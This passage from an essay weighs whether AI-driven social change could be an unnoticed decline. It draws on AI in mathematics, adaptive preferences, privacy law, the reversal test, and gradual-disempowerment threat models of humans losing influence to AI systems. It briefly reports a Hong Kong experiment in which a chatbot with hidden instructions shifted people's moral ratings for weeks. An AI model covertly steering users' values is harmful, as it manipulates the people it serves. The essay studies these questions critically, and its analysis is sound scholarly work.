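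Ordinary papers were changing too. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Some of the rise may reflect greater willingness to admit using AI, but few people in the dispute doubt that the change is large.

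The best-known argument for calling it a loss is *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then spend years discussing, simplifying and teaching. Problem-solving was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, problem-solving will improve while understanding gets worse. The medallists also worry about students, who develop their abilities by working on problems, and about AI systems drawing on earlier work without credit.

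In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, reads the same events as progress. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand and on proofs too long for any one person to follow. Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, Nguyen regards that as a discovery in itself.

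Part of this disagreement is factual. The medallists' main fear will have been mistaken if AI proofs turn out to be good raw material for human insight, but Nguyen's optimism will look misplaced if students stop acquiring the skills to interpret them. The longitude comparison also assumes that people wanted the answer and not the activity of finding it. That is plausible for sailors, but many mathematicians deny it about their own work.

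The rest is about the standard, and mathematicians disagreed about it before AI could prove anything interesting. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who value understanding as a means of solving problems. Gowers had made this point in an essay a quarter of a century earlier, and didn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong. But he agrees that there is a crisis. A mathematician who lived for solving problems may have lost more than one who lived for understanding, since a machine can take away the pleasure of solving problems without affecting the pleasure of understanding.

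The medallists' view that mathematics is for human understanding predates machines outperforming mathematicians at proofs. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 paper that already described human understanding as what mathematicians produce. In practice, however, universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they published, as M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, points out. By that standard, the flood of AI proofs is an enormous success. Doğan complains that the medallists blamed companies for pursuing output without saying how mathematicians should change their own incentives.

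The rules for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are an attempt at such a change. The committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that people could now solve important problems without understanding them or knowing why they mattered. The two previous conferences had each received about 800 papers, and the committee feared receiving far more. It therefore limited authors to five submissions each, made the papers public and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list still reached 1,665 papers, slightly above the range the committee had considered reasonable to expect.

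STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. A correct proof of an important theorem could be rejected because its authors can't explain it. The committee says that it still mainly evaluates the paper, and it calls the rules experiments. Still, they are a good example of what van de Poel and Kudina describe. When only people who understood a proof could write one, nobody had to decide whether the conference was rewarding the proof or the understanding. The video rule could seem like a loss to someone who cares mainly about true theorems, because it makes them harder to get accepted, but like progress to someone who thinks conferences exist so that people can learn from each other.

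Authorship has split in a similar way. Before AI, a single named author could be both the source of a proof and the person responsible for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026, lists among the values of mathematics that authors take both credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Its signatories want to reserve authorship for humans, and STOC requires every listed author to be human. Quanta's article on authorship reports that Anthropic, however, lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company. Naming Claude is arguably more honest about where a proof came from, but Claude can't take responsibility for the proof in the way a person can.

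Several mathematicians want to change what the profession rewards. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what new proofs have earned. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect an "ownership culture", built on who proved what first, to give way to one that values judgement, communication and deep understanding. They find the growth of knowledge extremely exciting but say it brings serious losses. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), would protect people's ability to understand mathematics but wouldn't keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

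A dispute at the California Institute of Technology suggests that people can sometimes agree on what to do without settling these questions. Students planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. By one organiser's count, two thousand mathematicians signed a letter against it and two thousand people applied to take part or judge. Quanta Magazine reports that after the two sides talked, they agreed to look for better proofs of old results, including one whose proof runs to more than 250 pages. Such proofs would add to human understanding and still give the problem-solvers something to work on.

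Without an agreed way to weigh results against understanding, even careful observers could miss a loss. Suppose mathematicians produce 100 important theorems a year, and 50 people understand each one. AI then increases output to 1,000 theorems a year, but only 5 people understand each one. Observers who value both results and understanding, but have no way to weigh one against the other, can't rank the second state above or below the first. Later the AI companies lose interest, and a profession that has trained fewer students produces 90 theorems a year, with 40 people understanding each one. Output has fallen and understanding has risen since the second state, so the observers again can't rank the two. Yet the third state is worse than the first on both counts. Observers who compared each state only with the one just before it would never find a decline, however accurate their records were.

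## What it means for a decline to go unnoticed

People can fail to notice a decline in three ways that are easy to confuse. Ignorance means not knowing that anything has changed. Underestimation means knowing about the change but thinking it smaller than it is. Acceptance means knowing its size and no longer thinking it bad.

Most of the young fishers in the Gulf of California didn't know about the decline, and the scientists Pauly described underestimated it. Old catch records can correct both mistakes, but not acceptance, because people who accept a change may already have read the records. If researchers showed the imagined society how common it had become to ask an AI for moral advice, many of its members might reply that they already knew and that the advice was good.

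Acceptance also differs from resignation. Someone who thinks a change is bad but sees no way to stop it has noticed the decline. Polls in which Americans say they worry about AI are evidence that people are noticing, whether or not they manage to do anything about it.

A society can come to accept something without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80% of the people born before a change object to it, but only 20% of those born afterwards do. As the older people die, the share who object falls from 80% to 20%. Researchers could tell this apart from people changing their minds by interviewing the same people over many years. The difference matters because it is easier to show that people have lowered their hopes if those same people once had higher ones.

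### Adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster pointed out that nobody could justify keeping the grapes from the fox by saying he doesn't want them, since he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

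Elster didn't think every adjustment was suspect. A Stoic who deliberately learns to want less is planning their own character, whereas the fox's preference changes without his noticing. Elster also separated habit from learning. Someone who moves from a village to a city may come to prefer the city. If they move back and come to prefer the village again, they had probably just got used to the city, but if they still prefer the city, they may have learned something. The test is sensible for individuals but hard to apply to a whole society that can't go back.

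Amartya Sen wrote of the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who learn to want little because wanting more would only make them miserable. He also cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier and thought that they had come to expect less. If so, their apparent acceptance was partly a mistake about their own health, which a doctor could have corrected.

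Martha Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had apparently felt no anger about their condition before a government programme reached their village. Yet Nussbaum thinks it is sometimes healthy for people to adapt their desires to their circumstances. A short child who wants to be the world's best basketball player, or a bad singer who wants to be an opera star, would do well to want something else. To tell these cases apart, Nussbaum relies on a view about what everyone should be able to do and be. By that standard, people can reasonably give up a dream that almost nobody fulfils, but the women's lack of anger is troubling because they lacked something every person needs.

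Dale Dorsey looked for a test that doesn't depend on such a view. In Dorsey's example, Erin wants to be a great dancer and trains for years, but fails. She takes up painting and, to avoid further frustration, makes herself prefer the life of a great painter to that of a great dancer. Neither life is obviously worse, so nobody can fault her for preferring something bad. Dorsey still denies that her new preference makes painting better for her. The reason is Independence, the principle that whether one life is better for someone than another doesn't depend on which is more likely to happen. Erin's preference changed only because a painter's life had become more likely.

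In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) replies that Independence rules out too much. The United States might do better to keep its customary units than to go metric, because it already uses them and switching would be expensive. Independence would also require people to ignore what they now care about when judging their lives. Nebel, who loves philosophy and has little athletic ambition, sees no reason to ignore those facts when asking whether life as a basketball star would have been better. Nebel thinks a preference for the status quo is sometimes rational, and concludes that Erin's preference may or may not count. If she learned that she could succeed as a dancer, seeing herself as a painter would give her some reason to remain one, though perhaps a weak reason.

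The point about switching costs is convincing. If a society has reorganised itself around AI advice, continuing might be better than going back. But whether the society has declined is a separate question, because it could still be worse off than if it had never started.

Nebel also distinguishes reasons to have a preference from reasons to think its object is good. It may be good for Nebel to prefer a philosopher's life, because that is the life available, but this doesn't make it the better life. Similarly, people who can't regain their influence over the economy might be happier if they stopped wanting it. They would then have a good reason to accept the change, though it could still be a loss.

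Nebel thinks the preferences in Sen's examples carry no weight because people have strong reasons not to want domination. That sounds right, but it means the badness of domination is the main reason they don't count, and adaptation explains very little. Dorsey later argued similarly in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that philosophers had paid too much attention to adaptation. So showing that people adapted to AI isn't enough to show that their acceptance is an error. A critic also has to find a factual mistake behind it, like the widows' mistake about their health, or defend a view about what is bad for people.

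### Judging a life whose values change

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. He now approved of the person he had become, though his old self had disapproved. On whether he had chosen rightly, Ullmann-Margalit writes, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

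Ullmann-Margalit describes three ways of going through such a change. People who opt know they are making a momentous choice. People who convert undergo a dramatic change of outlook, often a religious one. People who drift take one small step after another and realise only in hindsight that the steps added up to a big decision. Drifting is the closest to gradual disempowerment. The stakes look minor at each step, and a person's values may already have shifted slightly by the time they judge the next one.

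The philosopher L. A. Paul adds that people often can't know in advance what a new life will be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that having a child can teach parents something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. According to a summary by Oxford University Press (2021), Paul concludes that, on common assumptions about rational choice, people may have no satisfactory reasons for choosing either way. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

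People's later approval of a change may not show that they are better off, because the change may have altered the values they judge it by. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. They consider a nudge legitimate if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off, given good information and clear thinking. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) explains a problem that Paul and Sunstein found with this test. Suppose a government nudges someone who wants to stay childless into adopting, and the new parent comes to love the child. The parent will be glad of the nudge, but only because it changed what they valued. The same test would approve of a company that persuaded people to hand over their decisions, if it also persuaded them to like the result.

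Pettigrew argues that the natural fix, requiring approval both before and after a change, fails too. The requirement would also be far too strict for a society, since improvements that people at first opposed would not meet it.

Judging by later values has a further problem, because people's choices can affect which values they end up with. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines a writer, Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had. A society's values would also have kept changing without AI, so anyone judging AI's effects by later values has to say which later values they mean.

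Judging by earlier values avoids these problems, but it ties people to whatever they happened to think first. It is also complicated because people have views about how their own values should change. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. If he becomes less serious by spending time with a more frivolous friend, he will have changed as he wanted. Earlier generations may likewise have hoped that their descendants would disagree with them about some things. An observer who judges a change by earlier values needs to know which changes those people would have welcomed, and often can't learn this from old records.

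### Mixing earlier and later values

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and to average their values. If U₁ to Uₙ measure how good an outcome is according to each self, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to one, the value to use in deciding is

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

An invented example shows how this might work for a society. By the values people held before AI, the earlier condition scores 80 out of 100 and the later one 30. By the values they hold afterwards, the scores are 50 and 70. The change is therefore a loss of 50 points by the earlier values and a gain of 20 by the later ones. If the earlier values have weight w, the overall change is

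−50w + 20(1 − w) = 20 − 70w

This is a decline whenever w is more than 2/7, or about 29%.

Giving every generation equal weight, which might seem fair, can turn a decline into an improvement simply because the new values lasted longer. With one generation holding the earlier values and one holding the later values, w is 1/2 and the society has lost 15 points. If a second generation holds the later values, w falls to 1/3 and the loss shrinks to about 3 points. With a third, w is 1/4 and the society has gained 2.5 points. Anyone who finds that absurd has to give the earlier generation a larger share and justify doing so. Pettigrew discusses one possible reason, that a person who benefits from a past self's sacrifices may owe something to that self's values. People who live under institutions that others struggled to build might have a similar obligation.

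The scores also need a common scale. Decision theorists can measure how much a person values an outcome by asking which gamble between the best and worst outcomes that person would find equally attractive. But this doesn't show whether the gap between best and worst matters as much to one generation as to another. A weighted mix is still useful because people who use it have to state how much each set of values counts, though it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

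Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one time and unobjectionable from that of another, and does not force these standpoints into a single verdict. Someone could similarly report that a society had declined by its earlier values and improved by its later ones. That report would be honest, but it would not settle whether a government should act.

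### When the law follows expectations

In privacy law, changing expectations can alter the legal standard. To decide whether the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches apply, American courts since the late 1960s have asked whether the government violated someone's "reasonable expectation of privacy." In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they pointed a heat-sensing device at a house, partly because such devices were not in general public use. If everyone owned one, the protection might be weaker.

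Suppose people expect others to record two hours of their average day, and courts reject any new practice that adds more than half an hour to what people expect. A single practice that added ten hours would be illegal. But if twenty practices each add half an hour, and people get used to each one before the next arrives, the total reaches twelve hours without anyone breaking the law. Everybody could know these figures, and the courts would have applied the same rule throughout, but the rule would still have allowed the increase it was supposed to prevent.

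*Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that something like this is happening. It calls small intrusions "nicks" and serious, immediate ones "chops", and argues that the law concentrates on chops. Facial recognition in one grocery store adds only a modest risk, but in every building it would be oppressive. Security cameras once seemed wildly invasive and are now unremarkable. *Privacy Nicks* defines privacy as the degree to which human information is neither known nor used, so in principle people could measure its loss even after they had stopped minding. Its proposed remedies include outright bans on some tools and practices, which would still apply if people came to tolerate what was banned.

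To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to feel entitled to it. Someone who expects pickpockets at a crowded market hasn't given them permission to steal. People may likewise predict that a phone will track them and still think that it shouldn't. A court that treats this prediction as consent mistakes resignation for acceptance. The Supreme Court recognised the danger in 1979, when it imagined the government announcing on television that officials could enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the Court said that judges would have to ask what people were entitled to expect.

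Keeping the old expectations fixed isn't a safe solution either. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* criticises courts for treating norms as permanently settled, which can preserve old discrimination by race, gender or class. It also criticises courts that wait for norms about a new technology to become clear, because by waiting they give up their power to shape those norms. Some losses of privacy are also welcome. Families once hid cancer diagnoses, and few people regret that they have since become more open.

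Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is meant to give existing norms weight without treating them as binding. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular social settings, such as medicine or friendship. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) lists five parts of each norm: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Putting a video camera in a public street changes the terms, even though passers-by could already see everyone there. People can see which passers-by are looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera.

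Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms because they probably reflect a settled compromise between many interests. Always enforcing them would be far too conservative, because some new uses of information are highly beneficial. It would also leave the theory with no way to judge whether the old norms were good. Nissenbaum acknowledges the objection that norms may be established only because they suit powerful people, and hopes that a further evaluation will expose the "tyranny of convention".

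That evaluation covers whose interests a practice serves, how it affects ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it promotes the purposes of the setting. If patients fear that employers will see their medical records, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of medicine. Overriding a patient's wishes can serve it too, for instance when a doctor reports an infectious disease so that officials can contain it.

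The remedy separates the reference state from the standard of evaluation. An evaluator uses established norms to identify what has changed, and the purposes of the setting to help judge whether the change is bad. Lower expectations then don't automatically lower the standard, and an intrusive practice remains open to criticism even after people get used to it. Nissenbaum now thinks that an evaluator can judge a practice directly, even without an older one to compare it with.

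But the purposes of a setting can change too, and Nissenbaum says they are often its most disputed feature. People disagree about whether medicine should put prevention before cure, or long lives before the average health of the population. Still, nearly everyone wants medicine to keep people healthy, so researchers can check whether a loss of confidentiality drives patients away, even if the remaining patients no longer mind it. A similar check is much harder to find for moral advice. If people came to think that its purpose was to reach good decisions quickly rather than to help them think for themselves, they could evaluate AI advice carefully by that purpose and find nothing wrong.

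## The argument that AI decline claims assume a disputed standard

Anyone who objects when people use AI advice to settle moral questions quickly is relying on an older view of what moral advice is for. A sceptic can turn this point into a general argument:

1. A decline is a change for the worse by some standard of evaluation.
2. For values and norms, the available standards are themselves values.
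3. AI may change those values.
4. People before and after the change will therefore disagree about whether it was a decline.
5. No neutral standard settles the matter.
6. So anyone who calls the change an unnoticed decline presupposes the earlier standard.

A sceptic can accept all this and still think that AI could do great harm. The sceptic disputes the narrower claim that a society's values got worse without its members noticing.

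### From decline to disagreement

People often call any fall in a number a decline, as they do with birth rates, and in that sense premise 1 is false. Writers on AI could avoid the sceptic's argument by using the word this way, but they would have no grounds for alarm until they added a value judgement. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) openly add one, accepting that classing permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

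Premise 2 is true but weaker than it looks. People can judge a value by its effects, such as the deaths that an honour code causes. Preferring fewer deaths is also a value, but it needn't be one of the values that changed. Many Britons thought duelling deaths were a waste both before and after the practice ended.

The evidence for premise 3 includes the Hong Kong experiment, in which a chatbot with hidden instructions shifted people's moral ratings for at least two weeks. *Memetic Capture* (2026) makes a much larger claim. It argues that culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics and regulation. Bad politics and regulation then speed up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The paper cites social media algorithms as proof that this kind of influence already works on whole societies.

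That evidence is more mixed than *Memetic Capture* suggests. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes in an election campaign?*, gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. They found no significant effect on political polarisation, although three months is too short to rule out slow effects.

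Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that writers on gradual scenarios leave out people's ability to reflect on what is happening to them. People respond to their interpretation of a technology as well as to its effects, much as depositors who believe a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. They also organise, resist pressure and sometimes reverse a trend. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that slows it down.

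This is a good reason to doubt that values will change steadily in one direction without conflict. But people can fight over a change for decades and still end up with different values, which is all premise 3 requires. Jedlička also expects some people to become attached to AI, which could help it spread. The objection is stronger against the claim that the change would go unnoticed, since a public conflict over AI would be hard to miss.

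The "therefore" in premise 4 is a mistake. People whose values differ can still agree that a particular change was bad. People can also lose influence without changing their values. If a town council keeps its formal powers while AI systems come to make its real decisions, residents who still want to govern themselves will judge the change as their grandparents would. The sceptic's argument applies only where people come to want something different, and even then neither generation is likely to be unanimous.

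### Whether a neutral standard exists

Moral realists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau in *Moral Realism* (2003), reject premise 5. On their view, a whole society can be wrong about its own values, just as it can be wrong about what causes a disease. Disagreement between generations would show only that at least one of them had made a mistake.

A realist still has to explain how anyone could tell which generation that was. Evolutionary debunking arguments make this harder. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were true, so we may have less reason to trust them. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, on a wide range of technical and philosophical approaches, solving the alignment problem requires dealing with these arguments. We therefore can't assume that the values people held before AI were right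 just because AI hadn't influenced them.

Other philosophers look for a neutral standard in what people would agree on under better conditions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that right acts are those that fully rational people would converge on wanting everyone to do in the circumstances. The generations before and after AI could then both be wrong by a standard that neither invented. Sharon Street and others doubt that people would agree even under ideal conditions, because two people could reason perfectly from different starting values and still reach different conclusions. The ideal discussion is also impossible to hold, and AI might already have changed what the participants in a real one consider good reasoning.

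Relativists accept premise 5 but deny that it makes moral judgements empty. Gilbert Harman compares them to judgements about motion. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and neither description is uniquely correct. Similarly, a change can really be a decline relative to the earlier values, and people who hold those values can have good reasons to resist it. Some relativists, such as David Wong in *Natural Moralities* (2006), also argue that moralities serve purposes such as making cooperation possible, so some are inadequate by any reasonable measure.

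None of these views gives an observer a practical way to settle the dispute over AI advice, so in that sense premise 5 is probably true. But the sceptic's conclusion is too specific, because a realist who calls a change a decline is appealing to whichever standard is correct, and that could be the earlier one, the later one or neither. The sceptic has shown only that the claim of decline rests on a standard that some thoughtful people reject.

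### The comparison with health and poverty

Many respectable scientific claims rest on disputed standards. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* calls them "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. An example is "unemployment reduces well-being". If presupposing a value judgement were enough to discredit a claim, much of medicine and economics would be discredited too.

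In June 2025 the World Bank changed a standard that poverty researchers use, raising its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day. It bases the line on low-income countries' own definitions of poverty, and several of those countries had raised theirs. The estimated number of extremely poor people rose by 125 million. Yet Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) points out that, after inflation, the new data also put incomes at the bottom tenth of the world distribution 16% higher than the old data had. If the line had only kept up with inflation, about 540 million people would have counted as extremely poor in 2024, compared with 817 million under the new line.

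When the World Bank updated its poverty lines, it revised its whole historical series and kept the older estimates available, so nobody had to conclude that the world had become poorer. The *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) reports that 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022, while the earlier estimate was 1.3 billion. Both standards show a large improvement, so the claim that poverty fell doesn't depend on which line is used. A claim of decline under AI would be equally secure if the change were bad by both the values people held before AI and the values they held after it.

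Other choices matter more, such as whether to count poor people or measure their share of the population. By the Bank's line for upper-middle-income countries, $8.30 a day, the number of poor people rose from 3.7 billion in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2022. But the world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8 billion, so the share of people below that line fell from about 70% to 48%. Sen (1981), in *Issues in the Measurement of Poverty*, separates the question of who is poor from the question of how to combine poor people's circumstances into one measure. Here, whether poverty got better or worse depends on the second question.

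The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid value judgements by making conditional claims. An AI researcher might say, "If human influence matters for its own sake, this change was a decline." Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which conditions to study, and that value judgements recur throughout the research. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Psychologists who saw what institutions did to orphans had good reason to think that attachment is central to a child's well-being.

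Alexandrova instead proposes that researchers state their value judgements, check whether a finding holds under rival ones and, if it doesn't, consult the people concerned. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something like this between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public how to measure national well-being. It chose a mix of measures, including happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education.

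Researchers could follow the first two rules when studying AI, but the third raises the sceptic's problem again, because if AI has already changed people's idea of a good life, a consultation will reflect the new view.

Health researchers face a similar choice about whom to ask. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, wanted to know how much health people lose from each of 220 conditions. They surveyed mainly the general public because, although patients know their own condition best, those with chronic disorders may adapt and underestimate their loss. About 30,000 people compared pairs of imaginary patients and said which was healthier. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

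This is impressive agreement about a value-laden question, although the correlations are somewhat higher because each survey was part of the pool. Salomon and colleagues asked about health rather than overall welfare partly because they expected answers about health to vary less between societies. It is much harder to think of an equally simple question about moral advice.

The study is also weaker evidence that standards stay the same over time. A summary of the work by Salomon and colleagues describes people's views of health conditions as relatively constant over 20 years. But the new weights correlated with the older ones at only 0.70, and the original weights came from a small group of health professionals using a different method.

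### What people want as a standard

Kulveit and colleagues need a standard that AI doesn't change along with everything else. Their first footnote uses what humans want as its standard and sets justice aside. But AI could change what humans want. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 80 want human judges to decide court cases, 20 want AI to do it, and humans decide every case. A generation later, AI has changed what people want, so 90 want AI judges, 10 want human ones, and AI decides every case. The number of people who get what they want has risen from 80 to 90.

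| Whose wants count | People satisfied before | People satisfied after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People living at each time | 80 | 90 |
| The earlier generation | 80 | 20 |
| The later generation | 10 | 90 |

Their standard fits every row. By the first, the courts have become slightly better aligned, but a company that sells AI judges could have achieved that through advertising. By the second, the change is a steep decline, because that row assumes the earlier standard, as the sceptic predicted. By the third, almost any change that won people over would be acceptable. A want-based standard therefore can't establish a decline unless someone first decides whose wants count. Kulveit and colleagues admit in section 6.2 that they often lack external reference points, but having them wouldn't settle that choice.

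A better question for Kulveit and colleagues is whether people would get human judges back if they wanted them again. This question still applies after people's wants have changed, because it concerns what would happen if those wants changed again. If people wouldn't get the judges back, they have lost influence, however content they are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a person's disempowerment from a mismatch between the world and that person's values. But to call the loss of influence bad, Kulveit and colleagues would still have to argue that influence matters even for people who don't miss it.

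Setting justice aside makes sense in an analysis of who controls a system, but it also ignores the possibility that a society could satisfy most people's wants by oppressing a minority. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes one way such alignment could cause harm. Favouring one's own group can be a sensible way to live under corrupt institutions, but people who come to see nepotism as moral help sustain those institutions. An AI that followed their preferences would strengthen that attitude.

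In their fourth footnote, Kulveit and colleagues fall back on culture's effects on human welfare, which is reasonable if people agree about what welfare is. Alexandrova describes three conceptions that psychologists use: a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and functioning well. If people with AI advisers felt happier and more satisfied but became worse at handling their own problems, their welfare would rise on the first two conceptions and fall on the third.

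Many economists define welfare as getting what one prefers, which brings back the problem of changing preferences. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) notes that preferences can also rest on misinformation or reflect adaptation to hardship. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of the content of human values, some of which may not be comparable on a single scale. Still, the fourth footnote works well for harms such as hunger and disease, which are bad on all these accounts. Some philosophers try to extend this agreement with lists of basic human capabilities. Others would ask whether people changed their minds through persuasion or manipulation.

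### What almost any standard condemns

People who agree on almost nothing else can usually agree that a famine made a society worse. That judgment needs a far less detailed standard than ranking whole societies, which requires weighing wealth, freedom, security and much else against each other.

Human extinction seems the clearest case, but Sienicki and Sienicki class it as existential on the assumption that it would end humanity's future prospects. They note that someone who thought successors could carry on those prospects would need to classify it differently. Almost everyone would condemn an extinction that killed billions of people, but more would disagree about how bad it was if people gradually stopped having children while living comfortably among AI systems.

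The outcomes in the gradual-failure claim vary widely in how much they depend on a disputed standard:

| Outcome | Would people agree that it is a decline? |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems make most decisions while people grow richer | No. Some care mainly about living standards, others about self-government. |
| AI systems produce most culture | No. Kulveit and colleagues themselves don't think it obviously bad. |
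| Governments stop responding to citizens | Mostly, though some would accept it if the government ruled well. |
| Most people can't meet their basic needs | Almost everyone would. |
| AI systems or their effects kill everyone | Almost everyone would. |

The sceptic's argument therefore barely applies to the worst outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It applies mainly to the long period before them, when people are still well off and might not notice what they are losing. Christiano's slower scenario is open to the same objection, since people in it get richer for a while as they lose their influence.

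Other writers rely on disputed standards to different degrees. In Jedlička's account, Krook (2025) predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy, which is a loss only to people who value autonomy enough. Kasirzadeh (2025) describes manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations building up until society collapses. Few people would deny that such a collapse was bad.

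A writer can also warn about the earlier period without calling it a decline. Suppose the chance of mass destitution within a century is 1% if people keep their influence and 10% if they lose it. Even someone who is happy with AI judges and AI advice would then have a strong reason to worry. This warning is a claim about cause and effect, so it needs evidence that people who lose influence tend to lose their livelihoods later.

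The oil states that Kulveit and colleagues cite provide only mixed support. Qatar's citizens have little political power but are among the richest people in the world, while the migrant workers its economy depends on are much poorer.

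## Status quo bias and the reversal test

Most people who warn that AI could make society worse grew up in the kind of society they want to protect. Familiarity might explain some of their alarm, though that doesn't make them wrong. Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the present one, can be strong. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, including the one they already had. About 60% of customers with reliable service wanted to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58% wanted to keep theirs, and under 6% chose the more reliable service.

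*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites this survey as evidence that status quo bias is widespread. The paper counts a preference for the status quo as bias only if it is irrational. When experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered a swap, about 90% declined. The students may have grown fond of what they were given, which would not be irrational. But a judgement about what is good for society should depend on the consequences, not on what the person making it is fond of.

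### How the test works

Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test for people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were safe. They ask these people whether lowering intelligence would be good. Those who think that would be bad too have to explain why neither a higher nor a lower level would be better than the present one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

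The reasoning depends on the idea of a local optimum, a value from which any small change makes things worse. When a quantity can take many values, only a few are likely to be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one.

Believing that an increase and a decrease would both be for the worse requires a bigger coincidence when the changes are small. Suppose people take 5% of their moral advice from AI, some share m would be best, and outcomes get worse at the same rate on either side of m. Then 3% and 7% are both worse than 5% only if m is between 4% and 6%. If m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the chance of that is 2%. A rise to 60% is for the worse if m is below 32.5%, and a fall to zero is for the worse if m is above 2.5%. The chance that both of these larger changes are for the worse is therefore 30%.

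Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. That matters here because writers on gradual disempowerment mostly fear the total change. A critic could accept or even welcome a rise from 5% to 7% and still think that 60% would be terrible.

The test is more useful against people who defend the current level of something, whatever that level is. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to doing this when it worried about much longer lives. It said it wouldn't favour shorter lives either, but denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord point out that the council then needed to explain its position. Similarly, someone might oppose a rise in AI advice from 5% to 10% and, once it had happened, oppose both a further rise and a return to 5%.

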